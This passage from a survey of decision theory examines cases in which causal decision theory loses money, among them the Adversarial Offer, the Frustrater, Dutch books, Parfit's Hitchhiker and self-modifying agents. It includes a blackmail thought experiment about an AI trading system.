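| | Both predicted that he would stay | Both predicted that he would go |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither act dominates the other, so the causal theorist's commitment to two-boxing doesn't determine what he should do. The same is true of Elga's two bets when the agent faces them together, unless the bonus is larger than the prize for betting correctly on $D$.

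Fusco's reply works only if the agent has time for her beliefs to change. If the agent had to choose immediately in each problem, using the probabilities she started with, Elga's proof would apply and CDT would give the wrong advice about one of the bets. That is a problem for Armendt, who thinks CDT gives correct advice at every stage of deliberation, including the first.

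## Bets on which causal decision theory expects to win and loses

A causal theorist accepts Elga's losing bets only if she has no time to let her beliefs change. It would be worse for CDT if it recommended losing bets even to an agent who had finished deliberating. Several authors have designed such bets. The agent knows all the rules and could refuse at no cost, but she expects to gain according to the causal calculation.

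### A ticket that pays on survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, described on Arbital, adds a side bet to Death in Damascus. While choosing a city, the man may also buy a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if he survives. Death's predictions are perfect.

| | Damascus is fatal | Aleppo is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, no ticket | Dies | Lives |
| Go, no ticket | Lives | Dies |
| Stay, buy ticket | Dies, −$1 | Lives, +$10 |
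| Go, buy ticket | Lives, +$10 | Dies, −$1 |

Suppose the man starts out thinking there is only a 0.01 percent chance that he will go to Aleppo. He then puts his chance of surviving there at 99.99 percent, so going with a ticket looks like a gain of almost $10. Self-updating removes this confidence and brings him to even odds between the cities. But the ticket still looks like a bargain, because his expected gain from it in either city is

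$$0.5\times 10+0.5\times(-1)=4.50.$$

In equilibrium, he is therefore certain that he will buy a ticket and evenly divided between staying and going. He then dies, leaving his heirs a dollar less than if he had not bought one.

He would buy the ticket even if he never reached equilibrium. As in Dicing with Death, at least one city always seems to offer him at least an even chance, so buying the ticket and going to that city makes the ticket look worth at least $4.50.

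If the man tosses a coin that Death can't foresee, the ticket does gain him $4.50 on average. If Death has foreseen the result, Plommer's formula correctly implies that buying the ticket and tossing the coin loses him $1. But the man can also go to either city without tossing the coin, and he still thinks the ticket is worth $4.50 if he does.

To profit, the ticket seller only needs to know that Death is never wrong, and the man knows this too. She doesn't need to know where Death is or where the man will go. This answers an objection that a defender of CDT might raise, that she wins because she knows more than he does, as someone who has already seen the result of a race can win money from a perfectly rational bettor. The man can work out in advance that everyone who buys a ticket loses a dollar. The causal formula ignores this fact because it uses the probability that each city is fatal,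 not the probability that he will die if he goes there.

The defender could also say that the ticket reveals nothing new, because if the man may rationally think that Aleppo gives him an even chance, he may rationally bet on it. That is true, but the belief now costs him money, whereas in the original problem it seemed harmless because he was going to die whatever he thought his chances were.

### The Adversarial Offer

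Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, get a similar result with small sums of money and a predictor who is right only 75 percent of the time. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she thought he would not buy. The buyer has no way to randomize that she can't foresee. His net gains are:

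| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. A box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so

$$P(\text{money in box 1})=p_0+p_2,\qquad P(\text{money in box 2})=p_0+p_1.$$

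The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to $1+p_0$, which is at least 1. At least one box therefore has at least a 1/2 chance of containing money, and buying that box has an expected gain of at least $0.5\times3-1=0.50$ dollars. So CDT recommends buying a box whatever coherent beliefs he has. Self-updating can't change this, because it only takes him from one coherent set of beliefs to another.

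But the seller is right 75 percent of the time, so the box he buys contains money only 25 percent of the time. On average he loses 25 cents ($0.25\times3-1=-0.25$ dollars). As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. An agent who follows EDT would buy neither box.

Causal theorists answer a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find that answer less convincing here. Any theory does badly in a problem designed to punish its followers, but this buyer could have refused the offer and kept his dollar. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never pays to be worse off, because she expects the opaque box to be empty and wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. The problems also differ in practice, because anyone who can predict causal agents has a reason to make them the Adversarial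 Offer.

The objection about inside information fails here too. An outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside. She would know only as much about the contents as the buyer does, but she would still profit.

### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

The best defense would be to show that nobody can predict a causal agent this well, but the seller doesn't need to. The buyer will take one of the two boxes, so the seller could guess right half the time by tossing a coin, and with any higher accuracy she can profit by adjusting the prize. For example, if she is right 55 percent of the time and uses $2.10 instead of $3, some box still looks worth at least 5 cents more than its price, and she gains an average of $1-0.45\times2.10$ dollars, or about 5.5 cents, per sale. With an accuracy of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, any prize between $2 and $2/(1-2\varepsilon)$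 dollars works.

Most people are at least somewhat predictable, even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost. A causal theorist could say that people this predictable aren't following CDT. But it would be strange if no deterministic computer program could follow CDT, and a seller who had such a program's code could predict its choice perfectly.

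Suppose the buyer does have a coin whose result the seller can't foresee. If he is indifferent between the boxes, CDT permits him to toss it, and he then finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But under CDT he never has a reason to prefer tossing the coin. He could instead break the tie by alphabetical order, and the seller can foresee that choice. She could also put an extra cent in one box, and then it is unclear whether he should be indifferent.

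The seller might try leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomize. This would punish him for tossing a coin, but if he thinks she probably expects him to toss one, he will think both boxes are probably empty and keep his dollar.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that the seller watch the buyer and empty the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose, so CDT tells him not to, and he buys a box as in the original problem. A seller who can't watch could instead offer a larger prize the more the buyer suspects that both boxes are empty, so that at least one box always looks worth more than $1.

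Harper's requirement to choose a ratifiable act doesn't solve the problem either. If the buyer supposes that he has decided on one box, the other looks better, and if he supposes that he has decided to buy neither, both are probably full, so buying one looks better. If he can toss a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, the mixed act of buying each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable. But it is no longer ratifiable if she leaves both boxes empty for anyone she expects to randomize, because a buyer who supposes that he will toss the coin would then prefer to buy nothing.

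A defender of CDT could insist that a rational agent can always hide whether he is randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well call Newcomb's problem impossible. They reply in much the same way to someone who admits that such sellers are possible but thinks a decision theory need not handle them. Causal theorists use Newcomb's problem to recommend their theory, and its predictor is usually more accurate than the seller. A theorist who dismisses both cases would be consistent but would need another argument for CDT.

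### The Frustrater

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reach a similar conclusion, although they favor two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In their main example, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided $100 between the boxes according to what she expected the agent to take.

| | Frustrater predicted A | Frustrater predicted B | Frustrater predicted envelope |
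|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The two boxes' expected values add up to $100 whatever the agent believes, so at least one of those values is $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope. But if the Frustrater is right 90 percent of the time and divides her mistakes evenly between the other two options, people who take a box get $7.50 on average. To rule out mixed acts, Spencer and Wells suppose that the agent can't randomize, or that the Frustrater detects randomizing and punishes it severely.

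They also describe an everyday version, in which a commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which highway is faster varies from day to day. She believes that other commuters think as she does, so her choosing a highway is evidence that it will be full. This example makes the case harder to dismiss as a fantasy about predictors.

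Spencer and Wells give two reasons for treating this case differently from Newcomb's problem. One is that a two-boxer can explain why one-boxers are richer, since they nearly always choose in a room that contains more than a million dollars and she chooses in a room that contains $1,000. An agent who keeps leaving the Frustrater with an empty box can't explain her losses this way, because every room contains $140. Equal totals don't make the rooms equivalent, though, because the money is distributed differently. Someone who takes the envelope could usually have had $50 from either box, while someone who takes a box could usually have had $100 from the other one.

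Their other reason concerns what can guide a choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can know that she will take both boxes and also know that this maximizes causal expected utility. In the Frustrater, once she is confident that she will take a particular box, the other box looks better. Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational agent must maximize causal expected utility only if she can identify an act that maximizes it and would still maximize it on the supposition that she chooses that act. They don't simply require her to choose a ratifiable act. The envelope isn't ratifiable either, since each box probably contains $50 if she takes the envelope.

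This view leads them to reject causal dominance. In a variant, the agent presses a white or a black button, using either hand. The predictor has put $100 behind the button she didn't expect the agent to press. Using the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor correctly predicts 90 percent of right-handed presses and only 50 percent of left-handed ones. Right-handed presses therefore earn $15 on average, and left-handed ones earn $50.

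Spencer and Wells recommend using the left hand, although pressing the same button with the right hand would earn $5 more. A causal theorist will say that this repeats the one-boxer's mistake, because the agent gives up $5 for evidence that she has chosen the correct button. The total amount of money in the room is always the same here too, but many causal theorists would rather question the intuition than give up dominance.

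Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* shows how hard it is to defend both two-boxing and taking the envelope. Gallow's rival causal theory, which is stable, recommends both. With a perfect predictor, an agent who takes a box gets $40 less than the envelope would have given her, while an agent who takes the envelope gets $10 less than a box would have given her, so the theory recommends the envelope.

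If the money in the boxes is doubled to $200, the theory switches to recommending a box. This is because, supposing that she takes the envelope, it is $60 worse than a box. The switch is odd, since the box she takes is still sure to be empty.

Borchert and Spencer then add a fourth option, paying $20 for the envelope. If the predictors expected the agent to pay, they put an extra $40 in the envelope and in each box. Paying resembles one-boxing, because the agent gives up a little money for good news about something already settled. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should presumably take the envelope without paying. But CDT and Gallow's theory recommend taking a box, while EDT and a theory Spencer had developed recommend paying.

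### Is the envelope just the safe choice?

Solomon explains the appeal of the envelope as risk aversion, using a theory that Lara Buchak developed. Buchak's rule starts with an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. Box A's worst outcome is $0, so its value is

$$50\,r(p_E+p_B)+50\,r(p_B),$$

where $p_E$ and $p_B$ are the agent's probabilities that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and box B. A risk-neutral agent has $r(p)=p$. For a cautious agent with $r(p)=p^2$, suppose that $p_E$ is 0.5 and each box has a probability of 0.25. Each box is then worth $50(0.75^2+0.25^2)=31.25$ dollars, which is less than the $40 in the envelope.

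With self-updating, a risk-neutral agent's probability of taking the envelope would fall to zero. Solomon calculates that the cautious agent reaches equilibrium with a probability of about 0.85 for the envelope and 0.07 for each box if the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. All three options are then tied, so she may take the envelope but doesn't have to.

Risk aversion usually means accepting a lower average payoff for safety, but people who take the envelope get $40, while those who take a box get $7.50 on average. Solomon answers that these averages weight each prediction by its probability given the act, which causal theorists already refuse to do. This reply is fair as a defense of CDT but weaker as an explanation of the intuition, since someone who favors the envelope may be comparing the averages.

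Solomon accepts that risk aversion doesn't help in Death in Damascus or Dicing with Death, where the options carry the same risks. Risk aversion also doesn't stop the man from buying the survival ticket. With $r(p)=p^2$ and even odds, he still values the ticket at $11\times0.25-1=1.75$ dollars.

It also gives the buyer little protection against the Adversarial Offer. At first he has reason to refuse, because a box with an even chance of containing $3 is now worth $3\times0.25-1=-0.25$ dollars to him. But if he becomes confident that he will buy neither box, he has evidence that both are full. If the seller's wrong predictions are evenly divided between the two options he didn't choose, then in equilibrium he buys a box with a probability of about 0.95.

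The seller can also raise the prize to $3.50. Whatever the buyer expects to do, at least one box then has a 56.25 percent or higher chance of containing money, so buying it looks worth at least $3.5\times0.5625^2-1\approx0.11$ dollars. He is certain to buy, and the seller still gains 12.5 cents on average.

### Refusing to assign exact probabilities

These calculations assume that the agent has an exact probability for each prediction. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues that the agent's evidence may not support one. For example, you might draw a ball from a box of colored balls, knowing only that exactly three are blue and that one of those three has a red spot. If you draw a blue ball, the probability that it has a red spot is 1/3, but you have no basis for an exact probability of drawing a ball with a red spot.

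Similarly, a predictor's record may show how likely each prediction is given each act, but not how likely each prediction is overall, which CDT needs. If the agent shouldn't assign overall probabilities, CDT gives no verdict in the Frustrater and so doesn't forbid taking the envelope. Borchert thinks that if she assigns exact probabilities anyway and loses money, her beliefs are to blame rather than CDT, and that the same applies to the Adversarial Offer.

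The agent still has to choose, so she needs another rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss one that represents her beliefs by a set of probability distributions and chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. In the Frustrater, the envelope is always worth $40, while each box might be worth nothing, so she takes the envelope. In the Adversarial Offer, each box is probably empty on some distribution, so the buyer keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem, the rule still recommends two-boxing, because it is better by $1,000 on every distribution.

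This repair looks good but has drawbacks. The two boxes in the Adversarial Offer are roughly complementary bets, since whenever one is empty the other is full. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, but the cautious buyer refuses both. Borchert notes that this kind of rule can also lead an agent to refuse new information, which is usually a bad sign in a decision theory.

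The repair is also hard to combine with self-updating. If the buyer has exact probabilities for his own acts and knows how accurate the seller is, he can calculate exact probabilities for her predictions. Borchert objects to using act probabilities this way, because it leads the agent to reason that she should take one box since she will probably take the other. But Joyce's reply to Egan depends on letting an agent's inclinations affect her beliefs about the world. Someone who adopts Borchert's repair because of this objection would need a different reply to Egan.

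A buyer who knows that he follows the cautious rule can infer that he will buy neither box, even without exact probabilities for his acts. If the seller's mistakes are evenly divided, each box is then 87.5 percent likely to contain money, and buying one is worth about $1.63. Taking his decision into account therefore gives him a strong causal reason to reverse it. The rule protects him only as long as he ignores this evidence, which is readily available and relevant to what his act would cause.

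### Betting on the gap between causal and evidential expectations

Each of the bets above depends on a specially designed choice. Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) tries to show more generally that any difference between an act's causal and evidential expected utility exposes an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she finds acceptable one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens.

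The simplest version uses the man in Damascus, who has reached even odds between the cities. While choosing, he is offered a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. He expects to gain 0.5 from it, so he takes it. Once he has acted, but before he learns anything else, a bookie offers him 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He is now sure that he will die, so he accepts. He has paid 1 and received 0.5, and the two payments of 3 would cancel if he survived, so he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

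He could foresee all this, but the bookie will make the later offer even if he refuses the side bet. He expects to accept that offer either way, so the side bet still looks like a gain of 0.5 at the time.

A reader of *Dutch-Booking CDT* objected that adding a bet can change the choice itself. Suppose an agent can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, worth −10. She would almost never go right unless a cosmic ray disrupted her thinking, which would leave her another 1,000 worse off. Going right is therefore worth −10 causally and about −1,010 evidentially. A bookie might try to exploit this difference with a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if she goes right without being hit. But the bet makes going right the best option, so going right is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, and the difference disappears.

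Demski replied that the bookie can make the bets very small and offer one before the decision and the other during it. In the general argument, let $C$ be the causal expected utility of an act $A$ and $E$ its evidential expected utility, with $C$ greater than $E$. Let $X$ be the utility the agent actually gets.

1. Before she chooses, the bookie offers her a contract that pays $C-X$ if she does $A$ and nothing otherwise. She isn't yet choosing, so she uses her ordinary probabilities and values the contract at $P(A)(C-E)$. She buys it for a smaller amount, $2d$.
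2. While she is choosing, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for $d$. If she considers doing $A$, she expects $X$ to equal $C$, so the contract looks worthless. If she considers any other act, the contract pays nothing. Selling looks better by $d$ in either case.
3. She sells and has lost $d$, whatever she does and whatever happens.

If $E$ is greater than $C$, the bookie reverses the payments in the contract.

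Suppose survival is worth 10 to the man in Damascus and Death is never wrong. Before choosing, he thinks he is 50 percent likely to go to Aleppo, so going has a causal value of 5 and an evidential value of 0. The contract therefore pays him 5 if he goes and dies, and costs him 5 if he goes and survives. He is certain that he will die if he goes, so he values the contract at 2.5 and buys it for 2.

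While he is choosing, he could guarantee himself 5 by keeping the contract and going to Aleppo. But selling it for 1 and going to whichever city looks safer seems worth at least 6, so he sells. He has lost 1, and he dies anyway. An evidential agent who had bought the contract would keep it, go to Aleppo and collect 5.

The argument works only for acts the agent thinks she might perform, and the amount she can lose shrinks with the probability of the act. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain she will take both boxes would pay nothing for a contract about taking one. The causal and evidential values of two-boxing are the same for her, because supposing something she is already certain of doesn't change her beliefs. The argument therefore gives her no reason to take one box. It is more troubling for an agent who is still undecided when she acts, as the man in Damascus is after self-updating.

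Demski concludes that an act's causal and evidential expected utilities should be equal whenever the agent gives the act a positive probability, but is unsure how much weight Dutch books deserve. A causal theorist can point out that the bookie makes his offers at different times. A CDT agent evaluates an act differently while choosing it than just before or just afterward, and the bookie profits from this difference.

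The timing of a choice also matters in other cases. In *Frustration and Delay*, an agent can take one of two boxes now, or accept $1,000 to choose between them in five minutes. A brain scan has already been used to predict which box she will end up taking, and CDT recommends turning down the $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend the Adversarial Offer over two days, so that a causal agent pays a fee on the first day to avoid the choice she would make on the second.

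## Disagreement between earlier and later selves

A CDT agent who would pay to commit herself to taking only one box before Newcomb's predictor examines her would also pay to undo that commitment afterward. In an example from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, she pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000 behind. Once the predictor has gone, someone unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100. She pays again, because without the assistant she can take the extra $1,000.

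If the predictor foresaw all this, the opaque box is empty. She leaves with $800, which is $200 less than if she had never hired anyone. The example works only if the offer to dismiss the assistant surprises her. If she expected the offer, she would know the threat wouldn't last, and she wouldn't pay for it.

This reversal doesn't occur in every case where CDT and EDT disagree. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum. Chewing gum gives slight protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99 percent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. A CDT agent chews gum, and she would never have wanted to commit to abstaining, because a resolution can't change her genes.

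Nozick challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like this one, and Yudkowsky offers this difference as an answer. A causal theorist can accept it, because only an early resolution helps to fill the box.

### A promise in the desert

Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure without a mysterious predictor. A driver finds a man dying of thirst in the desert and offers to take him to town if he promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the promise, but the driver is very good at detecting lies. Both are selfish, and the man values his life at $1,000,000.

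In the desert, he wants his later self to pay. If he is going to pay, he can promise sincerely, and he ends up $999,000 better off than if he died. But once he is in town, paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing, so CDT recommends keeping the money. If he knows that he follows CDT, he can't promise sincerely, and the driver leaves him behind.

Following EDT wouldn't save him either. Refusing to pay would usually be evidence that the driver left him behind, but once he is in town, he already knows that the driver picked him up. If he notices himself refusing, he will conclude that the driver misread him. According to Arbital, the case resembles Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where an agent who can see the million has no evidential reason to leave the $1,000.

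Oesterheld and Conitzer, who criticize CDT, think it would be hypocritical for an evidentialist to complain about the reversal in Newcomb's problem, because an evidential agent also reverses when the boxes are transparent. Before she sees into them, she would pay to commit herself to taking one box, but once she has seen inside, she takes both.

Evidential agents can also do worse than causal ones by changing their minds. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case from Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90 percent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win the bet.

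A causal agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead. An evidential agent prefers the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. She expects to finish $7 behind, and before hearing from the predictor she would gladly have committed to backing the Yankees.

### Rachel and Irene

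Causal theorists have a more direct defense than pointing to EDT's troubles. Arbital quotes it from a dialogue in James Joyce's 1999 book on CDT. In the dialogue, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the account of anyone he expected to refuse an extra $1,000. Irene, who refused the $1,000, is rich, and Rachel, who follows CDT and took it, is not.

Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so she could get at most $1,000 whatever she did. Irene then asks whether she wishes she were the type who refuses it. Rachel admits that she does, but denies that this concedes anything, because she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

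Rachel distinguishes the value of a disposition from the value of an act. It would have been better for her to have the disposition to refuse, because the psychologist would have responded to it. Given what is already in her account, it is still better to take the $1,000. The woman who hired and then dismissed the gunman can say the same. She wanted as much money as possible throughout, but by the time she dismissed him, a commitment could no longer affect the opaque box. Even Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this explanation, and they say that most decision theorists don't find the reversal a compelling argument against CDT.

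The defense also applies to the hitchhiker. Once in town, he can agree that it was good to be a man who pays and still see no reason to pay now. But a man who reasons this way is unlikely to have reached town, so hardly anyone could follow the advice not to pay.

Arbital objects to Rachel's remark that she can't do anything now to change her type. For the psychologist's purposes, her type is whether she takes the money, and she is deciding that as she deliberates. Rachel could reply that deciding it now has no effect on what he concluded on Friday. They disagree, then, about whether one can choose one's type by choosing an act, and the dialogue assumes an answer without arguing for it.

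### Paying to avoid tomorrow's choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed a case in which the causal theorist can't point to a moment when the agent loses her influence. It adds an earlier decision to their Adversarial Offer, in which a seller puts $3 in each $1 box that she predicts the buyer won't take. She is right 75 percent of the time, so a CDT buyer takes a box and loses 25 cents on average. The longer version, Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, goes as follows:

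1. On Sunday, the seller predicts what the buyer would do on Tuesday and fills the boxes.
2. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will accept, and he has no way to commit himself to anything for Tuesday.
3. On Tuesday, if he hasn't paid, he may buy either box or neither.

The buyer knows the whole arrangement, and he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead, though perhaps not which one. The purchase would cost him 25 cents on average, so CDT recommends paying 20 cents to cancel the sale. He loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

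Putting the extra choice first gives the seller a sure profit, even though her predictions are often wrong. The simpler plan of selling him a box and then charging a small fee to undo the purchase would fail, because he would foresee paying the fee and so wouldn't buy a box.

Paying on Monday is sensible given what he will do on Tuesday. An evidential agent who knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. The problem is Tuesday's purchase, which he expects on Monday to be a mistake but on Tuesday to be profitable.

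In Newcomb's problem, the agent's view changes because she can influence the box before the prediction is made but not after. In the transparent version, an evidential agent's view changes when she sees the money. Here the seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence them on either day, and he needn't learn anything about them overnight. His evaluation changes only because on Monday he forecasts Tuesday's purchase as he would forecast anyone else's, while on Tuesday he evaluates it as his own present choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this much worse than the reversal in Newcomb's problem, though they say philosophers need to do more work on what such sequences of choices can prove.

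In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT has this result. On the version he favors, an act is rational only if it has the highest causal expected utility by the beliefs the agent has when choosing it. On Tuesday, neither buying a box nor buying nothing meets this condition, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect to gain 50 cents on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday.

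If she can foresee it, no state of belief is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, but could also accept that no option is either permitted or forbidden. A buyer who expects to take a box anyway should pay the 20 cents, but CDT didn't recommend a loss, because it never permitted the purchase. However, this leaves the buyer without advice even though he has a safe option, and the causal formula doesn't support the intuition that he should buy nothing.

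### The later self as another person

Ahmed argues that dynamic inconsistency undermines the case for two-boxing. The simplest argument for taking both boxes is that one shouldn't choose an act if one knows of a specific alternative that would turn out better. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and CDT violates it for sequences.

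His example, Newcomb Insurance, begins with a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what she has won, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The combined results are:

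| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

By the time she bets, she is almost certain that the predictor has foreseen her choice, so she bets "right". But taking one box and betting "right" leaves her $50 worse off, whatever the prediction, than taking both and betting "wrong". Taking both and betting "right" leaves her $50 worse off than taking one and betting "wrong".

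Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that the agent never controls both choices at once. When she chooses boxes, her later bet is like another person's act, which she can forecast but not choose. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, each better plan in Newcomb Insurance requires her to change both her choice of boxes and her bet. If she had changed only the boxes, she would still have bet "right".

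This is a good reply, and it explains why a principle about acts need not extend to plans. The agent also does well in this example. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, she takes one box, bets "right" and expects to win $125, as an evidential agent would.

The reply is less helpful with the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who regards his Tuesday self as someone else has a good reason to pay on Monday, but his critics already agree that paying is sensible given what he will do on Tuesday. Regarding that self as someone else doesn't make it any wiser to buy a box.

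Schwarz discusses a case of Gallow's that is harder to answer by appealing to indecision. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has already predicted both choices. She left the box she expected the agent to end up with empty, put $100 in the next box in the cycle, and put a debt of $100 in the remaining one.

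Suppose the agent has taken A. The contents then depend on whether the predictor expected her to swap:

| | Predicted that she would keep A | Predicted that she would swap for B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $0 | −$100 |
| Pay $60 and swap for B | $40 | −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better either way, so CDT recommends it however the agent deliberates. If the predictor is infallible, the causal agent is sure to lose $60. An evidential agent keeps her box and breaks even. The causal agent could also have avoided this loss by taking B at the start and keeping it.

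Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people each act sensibly but together ruin a shared resource. Here the people are stages of a single life. Schwarz objects that such tragedies can't arise among people who all care only about the total, as this agent does at both stages. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor leaves a debt in the causal agent's first box and nothing in the evidential agent's. But he admits that, strictly speaking, causal agents don't start with worse options, since the three boxes add up to zero for everyone.

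### What a causal agent would turn itself into

A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would rewrite its own decision procedure if it could, so CDT is also reflectively inconsistent. A single rewrite might fix this by giving the agent a better procedure. Arbital calls the procedure it would adopt "Son-of-CDT" and illustrates it with an agent that gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m.

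Suppose an accurate predictor will scan the agent at 8 a.m. and then set up Newcomb's problem. Any changes the agent makes to itself at 7 a.m. will affect the scan, so it can expect $1,000,000 if it turns itself into a one-boxer and $1,000 if it turns itself into a two-boxer.

Now suppose the predictor scanned the agent at 6 a.m. and used the scan to predict how it would rewrite itself and what it would then choose. At 7 a.m., the agent believes it can't influence that prediction, so it expects to get $1,000 more by becoming a two-boxer. It therefore writes a procedure that takes one box if the scan came after 7 a.m. and both boxes if the scan came before. For the same reason, the new procedure cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy made after 7 a.m. and defects against one made earlier, even if the earlier copy has rewritten itself in the same way.

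The clock time is a proxy for a causal relation. Son-of-CDT takes account of a prediction or a copy's behavior only if it is an effect of the rewriting. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents that Son-of-CDT creates will also treat the moment of the original rewriting as special. An outsider might find this arbitrary, because the two scans could be equally accurate and the boxes identical.

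Soares and Fallenstein show that the agent would even turn down some improvements. It will rewrite itself to cooperate with a copy that someone is about to make. But if it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it will decline, even though its preferences are the same, because it treats the copy's decision about rewriting as independent of its own.

A blackmailer can exploit this. In the Retro Blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has obtained the original source code of an AI system that trades stocks. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He is cautious and can predict the system perfectly from its code, so he will release the virus only if he expects the system to pay. Before he decides, the system can rewrite itself to refuse payment.

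If the system were the kind that takes this chance to rewrite itself, the researcher would see that in the original code and leave the system alone. But the system reasons that he already has the code, so rewriting itself now can't change what he finds there. If he is going to release the virus anyway, it would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. It therefore stays as it is, and the researcher collects the $100 million. If it is certain that the version he is studying won't rewrite itself, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid being changed.

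Any decision procedure that a CDT agent would adopt after its creation has the same weakness, because someone could always hold a copy of the agent's original code. Soares and Fallenstein add that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons.

A causal theorist can answer, as Rachel did, that CDT is about which acts are rational, and that a rational agent might, unsurprisingly, profit from having a different decision procedure. Arbital criticizes this answer as untidy because it requires one theory of rational choice and another of the procedure a rational agent would want to have. A theory that recommended its own use would make the second theory unnecessary.

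But a theory can recommend itself without being correct. Arbital concedes that an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option would choose "Alphabetical Decision Theory" over "Causal Decision Theory". Self-recommendation is more plausible as a test that a good theory should pass when nobody is rewarding or punishing procedures for their own sake, as here, where the researcher cares only about whether the system will pay.

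### Blaming the inability to commit

Another defense blames the agents' inability to bind themselves, rather than their decision theory. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

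Meacham treats binding as a set of extra options. At each point, the agent can choose any complete strategy and go directly to the outcome it would have led to. Meacham defines binding this way because willpower alone would gain the agent nothing. An agent who always carries out her plans but also always follows CDT can only plan to do what CDT will later recommend.

The case that prompted the principle involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any single piece doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many others, so she gains by accepting each one. She eats the whole apple and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop.

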